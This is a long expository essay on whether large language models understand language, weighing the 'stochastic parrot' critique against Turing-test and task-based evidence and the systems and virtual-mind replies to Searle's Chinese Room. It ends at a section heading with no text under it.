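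English has far more structure than this, and much of that structure comes from the world. People write about climbing for coconuts and tying with ropes because of what coconuts and ropes are like. Bender and Koller describe the messages on the cable as a "projection" of A's and B's intents into linguistic forms, and they agree that what O learns reflects those intents. People can often tell a good deal about an object from its shadow, which is also a projection. But Bender and Koller call it "hopeless" to reconstruct the intents from the forms alone. The octopus example illustrates this claim but does not prove it, so the claim is a natural one for the published replies to dispute.

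They also weaken their prediction by offering a way to explain away a counterexample. They discuss translation software trained on separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences. If it became as accurate as software trained on translations, they write, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggest concluding instead that accurate translation does not require understanding. A defender of the argument could say the same about any task a text-only system mastered.

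### The paper that introduced the parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* is mostly about the size of language models rather than meaning. Its subtitle is "Can Language Models Be Too Big?" BERT had 340 million parameters in 2019, and Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion in 2021, about 4,600 times as many. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors asked what the downsides of this growth were, who bore them and whether the field needed it.

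"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also raises environmental objections to large language models. It cites an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for a better network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. It questions whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, where rising seas are a threat, to suffer the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody is building similar ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

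They also argue that a very large collection of text is not necessarily diverse. The developers of GPT-2 gathered pages linked to on the discussion site Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of Reddit's users in the United States were men. The makers of another collection removed any page containing one of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. This removed pornography, but it would also have removed many pages written by and for gay and transgender people. The paper recommends that developers collect only as much text as they have the resources to document.

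Almost all of this would hold even if language models understood language. The paper discusses understanding when it asks whether the research effort going into these models is worthwhile. It says that "no actual language understanding is taking place", partly because scores dropped when researchers removed accidental clues from the tests. Those drops show that the scores exaggerated what the models could do. For the broader claim that the models have no access to meaning, the paper relies on Bender and Koller.

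The paper became famous before it appeared. In a May 2026 blog post, *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender recalled that Google had made it "an enormous news story" by firing her co-authors Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Mitchell's name appears on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

### What the parrot passage says

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes at the end of a passage on pages 616 and 617, under the heading "Coherence in the Eye of the Beholder". It begins with an example of how good the output of recent models looked. After a short prompt about a Russian mercenary group, OpenAI's GPT-3 had produced its own questions and answers, including a detailed biography of the group's leader.

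*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* calls a language model's text only *seemingly* coherent. People who talk to each other share some common ground and know that they share it, and each keeps track of what the other believes and wants. They use the same abilities to read a stranger's writing, forming a rough idea of who wrote it and what the writer assumes they know, and interpreting the words accordingly. They can't easily stop doing this when the words come from a machine.

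"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a machine's words are not grounded in communicative intent, in "any model of the world" or in any model of the reader's state of mind. The paper adds that they could not have been, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine cannot do so. On this view, if one side of an exchange has no meaning, the meaning that the other side finds in it is an illusion. The paper concludes that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together" linguistic forms from its training data, guided by probabilities but "without any reference to meaning".

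The paper gives an example of the harm this can do. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Translation software turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The translation was fluent, so its readers assumed he had meant it.

The reader's contribution explains how text with no meaning behind it could seem meaningful. It does not show that a language model's text is like this, because readers interpret a friend's letter in the same way, and nobody calls the meaning they find there an illusion. The claim that the model means nothing by its text depends on the argument that text alone gives no meaning. The reader's interpretation also can't explain everything a model gets right. When a model writes a program that runs correctly, the computer running it does not fill in what the model left out.

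*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 forum post, says that "stitching together" describes how a Markov chain produces text, not how a modern language model does. A simple Markov chain counts which words followed each short sequence in its data and picks the next word by those counts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> possible five-word sequences, so most sensible ones never occur in any collection of text and the chain has no counts for them. A Transformer instead computes its probabilities from learned weights and can continue a sentence nobody has written before.

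"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) acknowledges this and, in the same passage, contrasts Transformers with older models that looked back at five words or fewer. If the paper makes a mistake, it is in the wording. "Stitching together" sequences that the system "has observed" sounds like cutting and pasting, which is a poor description of multiplying vectors by weights. The random draw follows the probabilities closely, so the choice of words is much less haphazard than the sentence suggests.

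### Three things people call "stochastic parrot"

Bender, who has followed the phrase "stochastic parrot" on social media since the start, says its earliest users were mostly referring to the paper itself. People who had read the paper soon began to call language models stochastic parrots, and eventually the phrase reached people who hadn't read it. In January 2024 the linguist Ben Zimmer devoted a *Wall Street Journal* column to the phrase. Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab* reported on the column, including his point that "stochastic" goes back to an ancient Greek word for guesswork.

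People have used "stochastic parrot" to mean at least three different things. Some use it as a metaphor, which can be apt or misleading but yields no definite prediction. Others use it for Bender and Koller's argument from form, whose premises a critic can deny. It can also refer to the surface-statistics hypothesis, the claim that everything a model does can be explained by patterns in which words occur together. Researchers can test this hypothesis by giving models problems that such patterns would not solve, or by examining what happens inside the models.

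A person can accept any one of these views and reject the others. Suppose researchers found that a text-only model keeps an internal record of which hamburger is on which table and uses it to answer questions. That would be evidence against the surface-statistics hypothesis, but a defender of the argument from form could reply that nothing connects the record to any actual hamburger. The argument from form does not apply to a model trained on captioned photographs, but such a model might still rely only on surface patterns.

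*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* goes further and lists seven claims. One is that a language model can't be held to account for its statements, and so does not take part in the social practice of giving reasons. Another is that it can't revise its beliefs because its weights stay fixed after training. The post objects that critics who lose the argument on one version can move to another without admitting it. This does happen, but people who defend language models can also refute a single version, such as the claim about fixed weights, and then declare the whole objection refuted.

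### What Bender and Mitchell said in 2026

Five years after the paper, two of its authors published posts about how people use the phrase. Bender says the phrase was one attempt to "make vivid" what large language models do when people use them to produce text. She presents it as a description, not as an argument or an empirical hypothesis. Another of her descriptions is "synthetic text extruding machine".

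She also denies two statements that people often attribute to her. She has never said that AI is a stochastic parrot, because she rejects "AI" as a name for any technology. She also objects to "*just* a stochastic parrot". Calling someone "just" five feet tall places her on a scale and implies that she is shorter than one might expect. "Just a stochastic parrot" also places language models on a scale, perhaps of how much they can do, and Bender says that the people who add the word introduce that scale.

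Mitchell (2026), in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, had made a similar correction in March for a different reason. She is willing to talk about AI, but distinguishes it from the language models that are part of it. She writes that AI is not a stochastic parrot but large language models are, and that they "can be extremely useful" (quoted in PulseAugur's *Author of 'Stochastic Parrots' paper clarifies LLMs are stochastic parrots, not AI*). On this view, a system that combines a language model with a search engine and other software need not be a parrot even if the model is one.

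Mitchell says that the phrase was meant to name a mistake in reasoning. People associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that language models are intelligent because they produce it. In a comment on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, its writer objects that the phrase did not originally have this purpose, although the original paper warns about the problem in its next paragraph. But the paragraph that introduces the phrase already discusses how readily people see intent in text "whether or not" there is any, so Mitchell's account fits the original well. She is also right that the inference is invalid, but its conclusion could still be true, since someone can have better reasons than fluency for thinking that a system understands.

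### "Any model of the world"

Even if the phrase "stochastic parrot" is a description, it can be tested against evidence, just as biologists tested the description "whales are fish" and showed that it was wrong. The 2021 passage says that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the world. This looks like a claim about what happens inside the system, which researchers have since examined.

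Bender has made other remarks that sound testable. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said in a November 2024 lecture that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking it a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives a random answer from a fixed set. If this were literally true, a model would score about 25 per cent on an exam with four choices per question, but language models do much better. She may have meant only that training rewards likely text whether or not it is true, so that a true answer is a by-product. That is a fair description of next-token prediction, but it is a much weaker claim, because a by-product can still be reliable.

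The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) objects that "stochastic parrot" described models that only predicted text, and that today's systems are nothing like them. That difference also puts today's systems outside the argument from form, but Bender still applies the phrase to current language models. To justify this, she needs a reason to think that training beyond text prediction does not supply the meaning that text alone could not.

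The best answer to the challenge about world models depends on the word "grounded". On this reading, the 2021 passage denies only that a language model's internal states are *about* the world in a way that could give the text meaning, so the model may still contain organized internal states. The passage supports this claim by describing how the model learned, and it reports no findings about what is inside the model. Even a perfect internal record of the hamburger in a story would then be like a street map of no particular town. Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* defends a similar reading, on which the phrase was a technical description of what people can reliably infer from the output and "not an indictment of what the system could do". Its one quibble is that the words "without any reference to meaning" depend on how one defines meaning, which varies between fields.

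This answer is consistent, but if no internal record could count as a model of the world unless something else connected it to the world, then nothing researchers find by examining the network alone could refute the sentence. The sentence would also give no reason to expect that a language model will fail at a new task, or that its right answers are luck. And someone who doubts that text alone gives no meaning has no reason to accept that a language model works "without any reference to meaning".

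Searle similarly designed his argument from the start so that evidence could not count against it. The table compares his argument with the argument from form.

| | Searle | Bender and Koller |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The claim that running the right program is enough for understanding | The claim that a system trained only to predict text learns what the text means |
| What the system lacks | Any meaning of its own for the symbols, which mean something only to the people who use them | A link between expressions and anything outside language, including what speakers intend |
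| Would cameras or a body help? | Not if they only feed the program more symbols | Possibly, so far as the additional data reflect what speakers intend |
| Scope | Every program, however anyone developed it | Only systems that have trained on form alone |
| Evidence that could count against it | No behaviour could; a critic has to reject a premise, for example by arguing that something in the room does understand Chinese | A text-only system that kept responding well in new situations, unless its tasks turned out not to require meaning |

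## The case for understanding from what the systems can do

People find out whether someone understands Chinese by talking to them in Chinese, without first examining their brain. If a computer answers as well as a person does, a defender of machine understanding can ask why it should have to pass a stricter test. Searle had heard this objection, the "other minds reply", before he published in 1980.

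Searle replies that the question is what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them. He argues that he can't be attributing just a computation and its output, because these can exist without the mental state. He adds that "it is no answer to this argument to feign anesthesia". In his view, a science of the mind has to presuppose that minds are real and knowable, just as physics presupposes that physical objects are.

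Searle is right that a thing is different from the evidence for it. A high thermometer reading is evidence of a fever, not the fever itself. But doctors trust a thermometer unless they have reason to think it is faulty. Searle's reason for distrusting a computer's answers is the Chinese Room argument itself, so anyone who rejects that argument can still treat the answers as ordinary evidence of understanding.

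Critics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy object to Searle that if aliens landed and learned English, most people would credit them with understanding it long before anyone had studied their biology. The encyclopedia also raises an evolutionary puzzle: if creatures that really understood behaved exactly like creatures that didn't, natural selection could not have favoured one over the other. Searle can reply that evolution may have produced understanding as its way of getting useful behaviour even if other ways exist, just as birds evolved flapping wings although propellers also work.

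### Turing tests with language models

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, put OpenAI's GPT-4 online for the public to question. As a baseline, they included ELIZA, a 1960s program that picks out keywords and turns the user's statements into questions. With its best prompt, GPT-4 passed in 49.7 per cent of games, compared with 22 per cent for ELIZA and 66 per cent for real people.

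The following year, Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a controlled version, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, in which each judge talked to one partner for five minutes. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, ELIZA 22 per cent and humans 67 per cent. The preprint called this the first robust demonstration that an artificial system passes a two-player Turing test. The published version adds "on some interpretations", a reasonable caution because judges still identified real people as human more often than they did GPT-4.

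In 2025 the same two researchers moved to a three-party format closer to Turing's own. Each judge spent five minutes texting with a person and a system at the same time, then decided which was the person. A judge who guessed at random would choose the system half the time. The researchers told some of the language models to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

| System | How often judges chose it as the human |
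|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona therefore seemed more human than the humans it competed with. *AI systems achieve 50% pass rate in standard three-party Turing test*, an online summary of a later version of the study, reports that three suitably prompted systems reached at least 50 per cent, one more than in 2025.

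Searle assumed for the sake of argument that a machine could pass the Turing test, and some systems now pass five-minute versions of it, but the results are weak evidence of understanding. Persona instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score, though a paragraph about slang can't have taught it to understand English. GPT-4o, which could write working computer programs, did no better than ELIZA. In the 2023 test, judges explained their decisions mainly by linguistic style (35 per cent) and by social and emotional traits (27 per cent). Passing shows that a system can sound like a person, and a system may fail only because it sounds like an assistant. Tasks that can't be done better by sounding human would provide better evidence of understanding.

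### Could a model look up its replies?

In 1981 Ned Block described how a table of stored replies could pass any Turing test of limited length. Its makers list every possible conversation up to that length, with a sensible reply at each turn, and the machine only has to look up the right reply and print it. Block thought it obvious that such a machine has no intelligence of its own, however good its replies, and concluded that intelligence can't be just a capacity to behave in the right way.

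Some people describe language models in similar terms. *Against LLM Reductionism* lists retrieval from "a massive look-up table" among the common ways of dismissing them. Taken literally, this is impossible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different strings of 1,000 tokens is

$$50{,}000^{1{,}000} \approx 10^{4{,}699}$$

If only two continuations made sense at each point in a 1,000-token text, there would be about 10<sup>301</sup> sensible strings. The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, and a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters stores about 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, so it couldn't store a reply to every string. Language models do memorize some passages, but they have to compute their replies to nearly everything else.

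The calculation does not rule out clever recombination. Twenty sentence frames with three blanks each and a list of 1,000 words to fill them would fit on a few pages, but they can produce 20 billion sentences. ELIZA works roughly like this. Counting a system's outputs therefore can't show whether it rearranges phrases or keeps track of what they describe.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* proposes a sharper distinction between memorizing and knowing. A system memorizes if its description has to grow with the number of answers it can give, and it knows a domain if a fixed description can produce an unlimited number of correct answers. By this definition, Block's machine memorizes, while a short program for long multiplication knows multiplication. The definition measures generalization, which Searle already grants to an adding machine.

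The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks the size of the table is irrelevant. In a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, he argues that once Block has described an unintelligent system with good outputs, how large such a system must be is an open question. He says language models prove that it need not be larger than the universe. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The rest of his argument stands, because no behaviour logically guarantees intelligence, but behaviour can still be evidence of it. Nobody can build Block's machine, so a good conversation is still a reason to think that something other than lookup produced it.

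### Predicting text and tracking its subject

Some defenders of machine understanding think next-token prediction is a reason to expect a language model to understand, though critics often cite it as a reason to think it can't. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used the example of a detective novel that ends with the words "the murderer is" and a name. The most frequent name in the novel is probably the detective's, so a reader has to follow the clues to predict the right one.

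The training penalty from the first section quantifies this. A model that can only assign equal probability to ten suspects gives the murderer a probability of 0.1 and incurs a penalty of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. If it uses the clues to raise that probability to 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.1.

The general argument is that a model that predicts a wide enough range of text well enough should end up tracking, at least in part, what the text is about. What people write depends partly on their subject, so a model that keeps track of the subject can predict some tokens that word patterns leave uncertain. Training favours whatever reduces prediction error, and the model is far too small to memorize every case.

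The difficulty lies in "well enough". If one token in 10,000 depends on solving a mystery, following the clues lowers the average penalty by only about 0.0002. Training may produce a simpler shortcut that works for most novels, such as guessing the least suspicious character. So the argument gives a reason to expect some tracking but doesn't establish which subjects a particular model tracks or how well. It also leaves open what would connect the model's record of a real event to that event.

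### Tasks that recall does not explain

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, looked for tasks on which familiar word patterns would lead a model to a wrong answer. They wrote rules for small invented languages, described the rules in ordinary English and gave no examples of the output. They then tested each rule 50 times on GPT-4o, on Alibaba's Qwen3 with and without intermediate reasoning, and on two open models, OLMo-2 and Llama-3.

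In one group of tasks, the prompt included a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. Some prompts asked for a normal English story anyway, and others for a story in a language made of those pairs. A model that only echoed its prompt would use the rare pairs about equally often in both. For GPT-4o, the rare pairs made up a median of 0.2 per cent of all letter pairs in the English stories and 57 per cent in the invented language. The figures for OLMo-2 were 0.6 and 71 per cent. Llama-3 showed no reliable difference.

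In another group of tasks, the models had to add an irrelevant verb beside each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". When the instructions also said that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning to the main verb, every model chose less similar verbs. This goes against normal English usage, in which neighbouring verbs are usually related.

The hardest tasks were translations between two invented systems. In one task, "-qw" marked the past tense in the first system but the future tense in the second, so a model that copied the ending would get the tense wrong. A harder version had about 17 rules, and its correct answers shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen3 with reasoning had a median score of 0.65 on this version, where 1 is a perfect match, and sometimes matched the answer exactly. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo-2 and Llama-3 scored 0.

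The models are unlikely to have recalled their answers from training. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts. Simple patterns of which words occur together also don't explain how a model could apply tense and family relationships to unfamiliar symbols. The results are good evidence against the surface-statistics hypothesis, at least for the better models.

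These results are much weaker evidence against Bender and Koller. Llama-3 was the only model in the group that had trained on little besides predicting text, so it came closest to their definition of a language model, and it gave the weakest results. It beat random strings on the easier translation, but a model can do that by copying suitable pieces of the prompt. The best results came from a system with a good deal of post-training, and only when it wrote out intermediate steps first.

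In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) treat such steps as central. They think the parrot metaphor suited earlier models but not those that can test a line of thought in text, detect an error and try a different approach. They point out that parrots don't gain information from their own utterances. They still deny that these models understand in a philosophically demanding sense, and expect their reasoning to stay brittle because it lacks grounding and common sense.

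Open problems in mathematics offer another way to rule out recall, since nobody has published a solution that a model could reproduce. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of such problems, and language models have reportedly produced correct proofs for some.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that these proofs don't change their view that current systems lack general intelligence. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who thinks such results mostly come from rapidly searching and recombining existing techniques. They also note that some Erdős problems are open because few people have tried them. Both are good reasons not to call the models great mathematicians. But recombining techniques into a valid proof is very different from stitching together words that often occur together, and mathematicians do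 much of their own work by recombining techniques.

Mathematics, however, is an easy case for a system that works with symbols. A proof can be correct even if nothing connects its terms to physical objects, and developers can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. Someone could be impressed by the proofs and still doubt that the model knows what a hamburger is.

### From performance to a mind

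In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks (2026) argued from such performances that current language models have general intelligence by any reasonable standard that people also meet. They wrote that when we judge other people, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". (This is the linguist Leon Bergen, not Benjamin Bergen of the Turing tests.)

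Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the levels of evidence they use. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and they think the best models have reached it. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any people make. They say we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we now have for the models.

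Some critics objected to the definitions. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term with its own history. In the Daily Nous comments, Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and his co-authors start by defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but then dismiss a demand for bodily skills as biased towards humans. These criticisms of the headline claim are fair, but they matter less here because a system could understand a story without having general intelligence.

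Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, rejects the comparison between language models and people. He argues that we don't know how human minds produce intelligent behaviour, but we do know how language models work, because people designed them to predict tokens. In his view, that mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so we don't need to attribute understanding to them. He would change his mind if the known mechanism could not fully account for a model's behaviour.

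This standard is too strict. If neuroscientists one day explain all human behaviour by the firing of neurons, nobody should conclude that people never understood anything. Saying that a model predicts tokens describes its task but not its method, just as saying that a chess program picks strong moves doesn't explain how it finds them. According to the argument from prediction, understanding, or something like it, might be part of that method.

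Maudlin gives a better version of the objection. A shopper can usually trust a glance to tell that an apple is real, but not if he knows that many people have been making convincing fakes. Maudlin says that what we know about a computer's origins should likewise affect what we infer from its behaviour. Language models have trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so imitation is a serious rival explanation when one of them sounds thoughtful or hurt. Imitation is a much poorer explanation for a correct proof that nobody had written before.

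Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim of Chen and his co-authors to functionalism. The claim suits functionalists, but inferring understanding from behaviour doesn't require functionalism. People who believe in immaterial souls also judge from conversation whether other people understand them.

The comment also cited the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, to argue that intelligence does not require movement. In the lecture slides *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) counts the comment among arguments that appropriate the experiences of disabled people to assert the humanity of AI. She says such analogies end up dehumanizing the people in them. The example is also weak as an argument because Hawking had a body and had learned language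 as other children do, so his case can't show what a system that never had a body could learn.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further than Chen and his co-authors. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that systems such as ChatGPT have understanding, knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions. They start with everyday observations, such as ChatGPT answering a question or suggesting a restaurant. They then argue that answering a question involves understanding it and usually knowing the answer, that knowing something involves believing it, and that acting involves intending. They leave consciousness out of the argument.

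Cappelen and Dever argue that a true description of how a system works doesn't exclude other true descriptions, so calling a language model "just" a next-token predictor doesn't rule out that it understands. A person's brain is made of cells exchanging chemicals, for example, and that person can also like jazz. They also argue that they can use what a system does as evidence without first having a theory of what minds are.

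The argument then depends on whether ChatGPT literally answers questions. We say that a satnav tells the driver to turn left, but few people infer that it wants the driver to arrive. Cappelen and Dever defend the literal reading, but a follower of Searle can say that the man in the room also "answers" questions about hamburgers, in a sense that doesn't require understanding them. The argument is more effective against critics who readily say that a model answered, misread or ignored a question and then deny that it could understand one.

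### Failures that people would not make

A student who can define a concept can usually apply it, which is why short exams work. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) showed in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that it is unsafe to assume the same of language models. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to fill in a missing line of such a poem, it chose a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. Across literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, the models tested defined concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time but often failed to apply them.

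They call this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They argue that an exam written for people tests a model's understanding only if models that misunderstand make the same kinds of mistakes as people. If a model can recite a definition without understanding the concept, its correct answer is much weaker evidence of understanding than a student's would be.

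Rewording can have a similar effect. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which Zimmerman and colleagues cite, varied the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems, and models' scores fell. They fell much further when the researchers added a remark that didn't affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis.

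Developers may also train a model on the test itself or on close copies of it, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical tests on which models kept giving correct answers even after researchers removed key inputs. They also describe a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but people became less confident when the evidence was thin, while the models tended to stay confident.

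Most of these measurements are of models from 2024 and 2025, so they can't show how often the strongest systems of late 2026 make the same mistakes. Some of the weaknesses have clearly survived in milder form. Even Chen and colleagues, who have every reason to play the problem down, say only that fabricated statements are becoming less common. Kempt and Lavie still consider reasoning models brittle, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues report that the framing of a question still affects current systems. The evidence that such systems *must* fail on new problems is much weaker.

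A system may understand something even if it makes mistakes that no person would make. People see two equal lines as different lengths when one has arrowheads pointing outward and the other has them pointing inward, and a creature that didn't make this mistake might wonder whether we can really see. According to Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell finds it remarkable that people can apply concepts to new situations by analogy and metaphor. She allows that AI might one day understand as well as we do, perhaps in a different way.

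A failure matters most when it reveals that earlier successes had another cause. If a model diagnoses a patient equally well without the X-ray, its previous diagnoses were not evidence that it could read X-rays. A model that invents a reference in an otherwise correct proof has made a bad mistake, but the proof is correct, and someone still has to explain how the model found it.

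## Whether something other than the man in the room understands

Anyone who takes good answers as evidence of understanding has to say what understands. In the Chinese room it doesn't seem to be the man, who says he knows no Chinese. Searle concludes that nothing in the room understands the language. Many critics accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese but reject Searle's conclusion. The room also contains a rulebook, records and a long calculation, and the man's ignorance may not show whether the system they form understands Chinese.

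### The man as a processor

Searle called the most familiar version of this objection the systems reply. It holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the stock of Chinese symbols and the scratch paper. The philosopher Georges Rey compared the man to a computer's central processing unit, the chip that carries out a program's instructions. Defenders of Strong AI can say that the whole system understands the hamburger story without claiming that the chip does.

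According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Boden thought that Searle was looking for understanding in the wrong place. We say that a person, not the person's brain, understands English, although the brain makes this possible. She also pointed out that the man is conscious and a chip isn't. Readers therefore imagine the room from the man's point of view and easily overlook the rest of it.

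Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. Then, in Searle's words, "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him". The man still wouldn't know which of the Chinese words he writes means "hamburger", so Searle concluded that the system doesn't know either. He admitted some embarrassment at giving even this answer, because he found it so implausible that a man who knows no Chinese and some bits of paper could together understand it.

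Memorizing the rulebook shows that the man's failure to understand Chinese was not due to the rules being on paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this step to Andy Clark and David Chalmers's example of Otto, a man who has lost his memory and relies on a notebook instead. If the notebook can serve as Otto's memory, then moving a notebook's contents into someone's head should preserve whatever the person and the notebook could do together. So if the man and his rulebook together understood Chinese, the man who has memorized it should too.

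Memorizing the room's rules would be an enormous feat, though Searle can imagine a man with enough time and a good enough memory. Robert Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, objects that nobody knows what it would be like to be that man, so Searle can't simply assert that the man would understand nothing. Damper recalls learning multiplication tables by rote as a child and feeling that he understood multiplication better the more he used them.

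Damper grants that he had a teacher, whereas the man doesn't know that the symbols are questions. This difference matters because a child can check that 3 × 4 is 12 by counting three rows of four coins, and the man has nothing to check his symbols against. Damper's example is a reason to be less certain that the man understands nothing. Other critics accept that he understands nothing, but argue that this doesn't settle whether something else does.

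### What is false of the man may be true of a part of him

Copeland says in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* that the original argument has an elementary flaw. He compares it to arguing that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because its cleaner has never done so. Damper objects to a similar example of Copeland's, saying that a company can own things only because the law allows it to, and that the room has no parallel to this. But Copeland's point is about the argument's form, and one case with a true premise and a false conclusion is enough to show that the form is invalid.

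When the man memorizes the rulebook, the system becomes part of him, so the argument has to run in the other direction. Copeland finds two assumptions in it:

1. The system is part of the man.
2. If the man can't understand Chinese, no part of him can.

The conclusion now follows, but Copeland says that Searle gives no reason to believe the second assumption, which rests on the principle that a person can do whatever any part of him can do. As a counterexample, Copeland imagines that AI researchers imprint a program on a small area of a man's brain without harming his other abilities. The program proves theorems in tense logic, a branch of logic that deals with past and future. The man sees the formulas appear on a screen, but they mean nothing to him, so a part of his brain can prove theorems that he can't.

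Searle could say that the man can prove the theorems without realizing it. But then the man who memorized the rulebook might also understand Chinese without realizing it. Searle can't easily agree with Boden that only whole people understand things either, because, as Copeland points out, Searle saw nothing odd in saying that his own brain understands English.

A follower of Searle might answer that proving theorems requires no understanding, so the story doesn't show that a part of someone could *understand* what the whole person can't. Copeland sees no good reason to make an exception for understanding. His position is stronger, because Searle's argument depends on the principle. If nobody has given a reason to believe the principle, the argument hasn't established its conclusion, even if the principle is true.

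Other critics doubt that the man becomes the system. In a passage that appears in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply*, Ned Block says that the man would implement a system that understands Chinese, but would not understand Chinese himself and might not even know he was implementing the system. John Haugeland similarly argued that the man's failure to understand is irrelevant, because he only carries out the steps that produce another mind. David Cole compared the result to multiple personality. On his view, the man's head would contain an English speaker and a Chinese speaker, and the English speaker would not understand what the Chinese speaker was saying.

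Searle had already considered a reply of this kind in 1980. He said the two subsystems would be "not even remotely alike", because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. But that is how the symbols seem to the English speaker. If someone asks in Chinese what a hamburger is, the answer will describe a patty of minced beef in a bun, since Searle allows the program to answer like a native speaker. Searle won't accept that answer as evidence of understanding, and his critics won't accept the English speaker's ignorance as evidence against it. It is hard to think of a question to the Chinese subsystem whose answer both sides would accept as evidence.

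### Virtual minds

Marvin Minsky, and separately Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, suggested in 1980 that running a program might create a new agent, distinct from both the man and the whole system of man and papers. This is the virtual mind reply, and it lets a defender of Strong AI say that the new agent understands without claiming that the whole system does. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares such agents to the characters in a video game. One console can run a clever character who speaks only Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, but nobody would describe the console itself as both clever and stupid.

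Cole thinks Searle's restaurant stories make it easy to overlook the possibility that something other than the man understands, because the questions are all about the characters in the stories. A program that could pass an unrestricted Turing test would also have to answer questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be about Searle. Apart from how diligently he follows the rules, his memories, opinions and personality would not affect them, so if the answers express anyone's beliefs, those beliefs are not his.

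Cole also imagines a single program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in each language describe the memories and opinions of a different person, who claims not to know the other language. If there is a mind behind each set of answers, one knows Korean and the other doesn't, so they can't be the same mind. Neither can be the mind of the English speaker in the room, who knows neither language.

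This argument can't show that there are any such minds. A novelist can write letters from a Chinese woman and a Korean man who know nothing of each other, and nobody concludes that either of them exists. Cole's main conclusion is only that *if* running the program creates understanding, the one who understands is not the man. That is enough to answer Searle, because it means the man would say he knows no Chinese whether or not the program had created a mind, so his report isn't evidence either way.

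In an earlier thought experiment, Cole questioned how far we should trust the parts of a system to judge the whole. He imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and aware of exchanging chemicals with its neighbours. These neurons would doubt that together they produced someone who understood English, and they would be wrong. Searle could answer that we already know that brains produce understanding and don't know this about programs. That is true, but it doesn't make the man's judgment about the whole room more reliable than the neurons' judgment about the whole brain.

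### Why Searle's defenders are not persuaded

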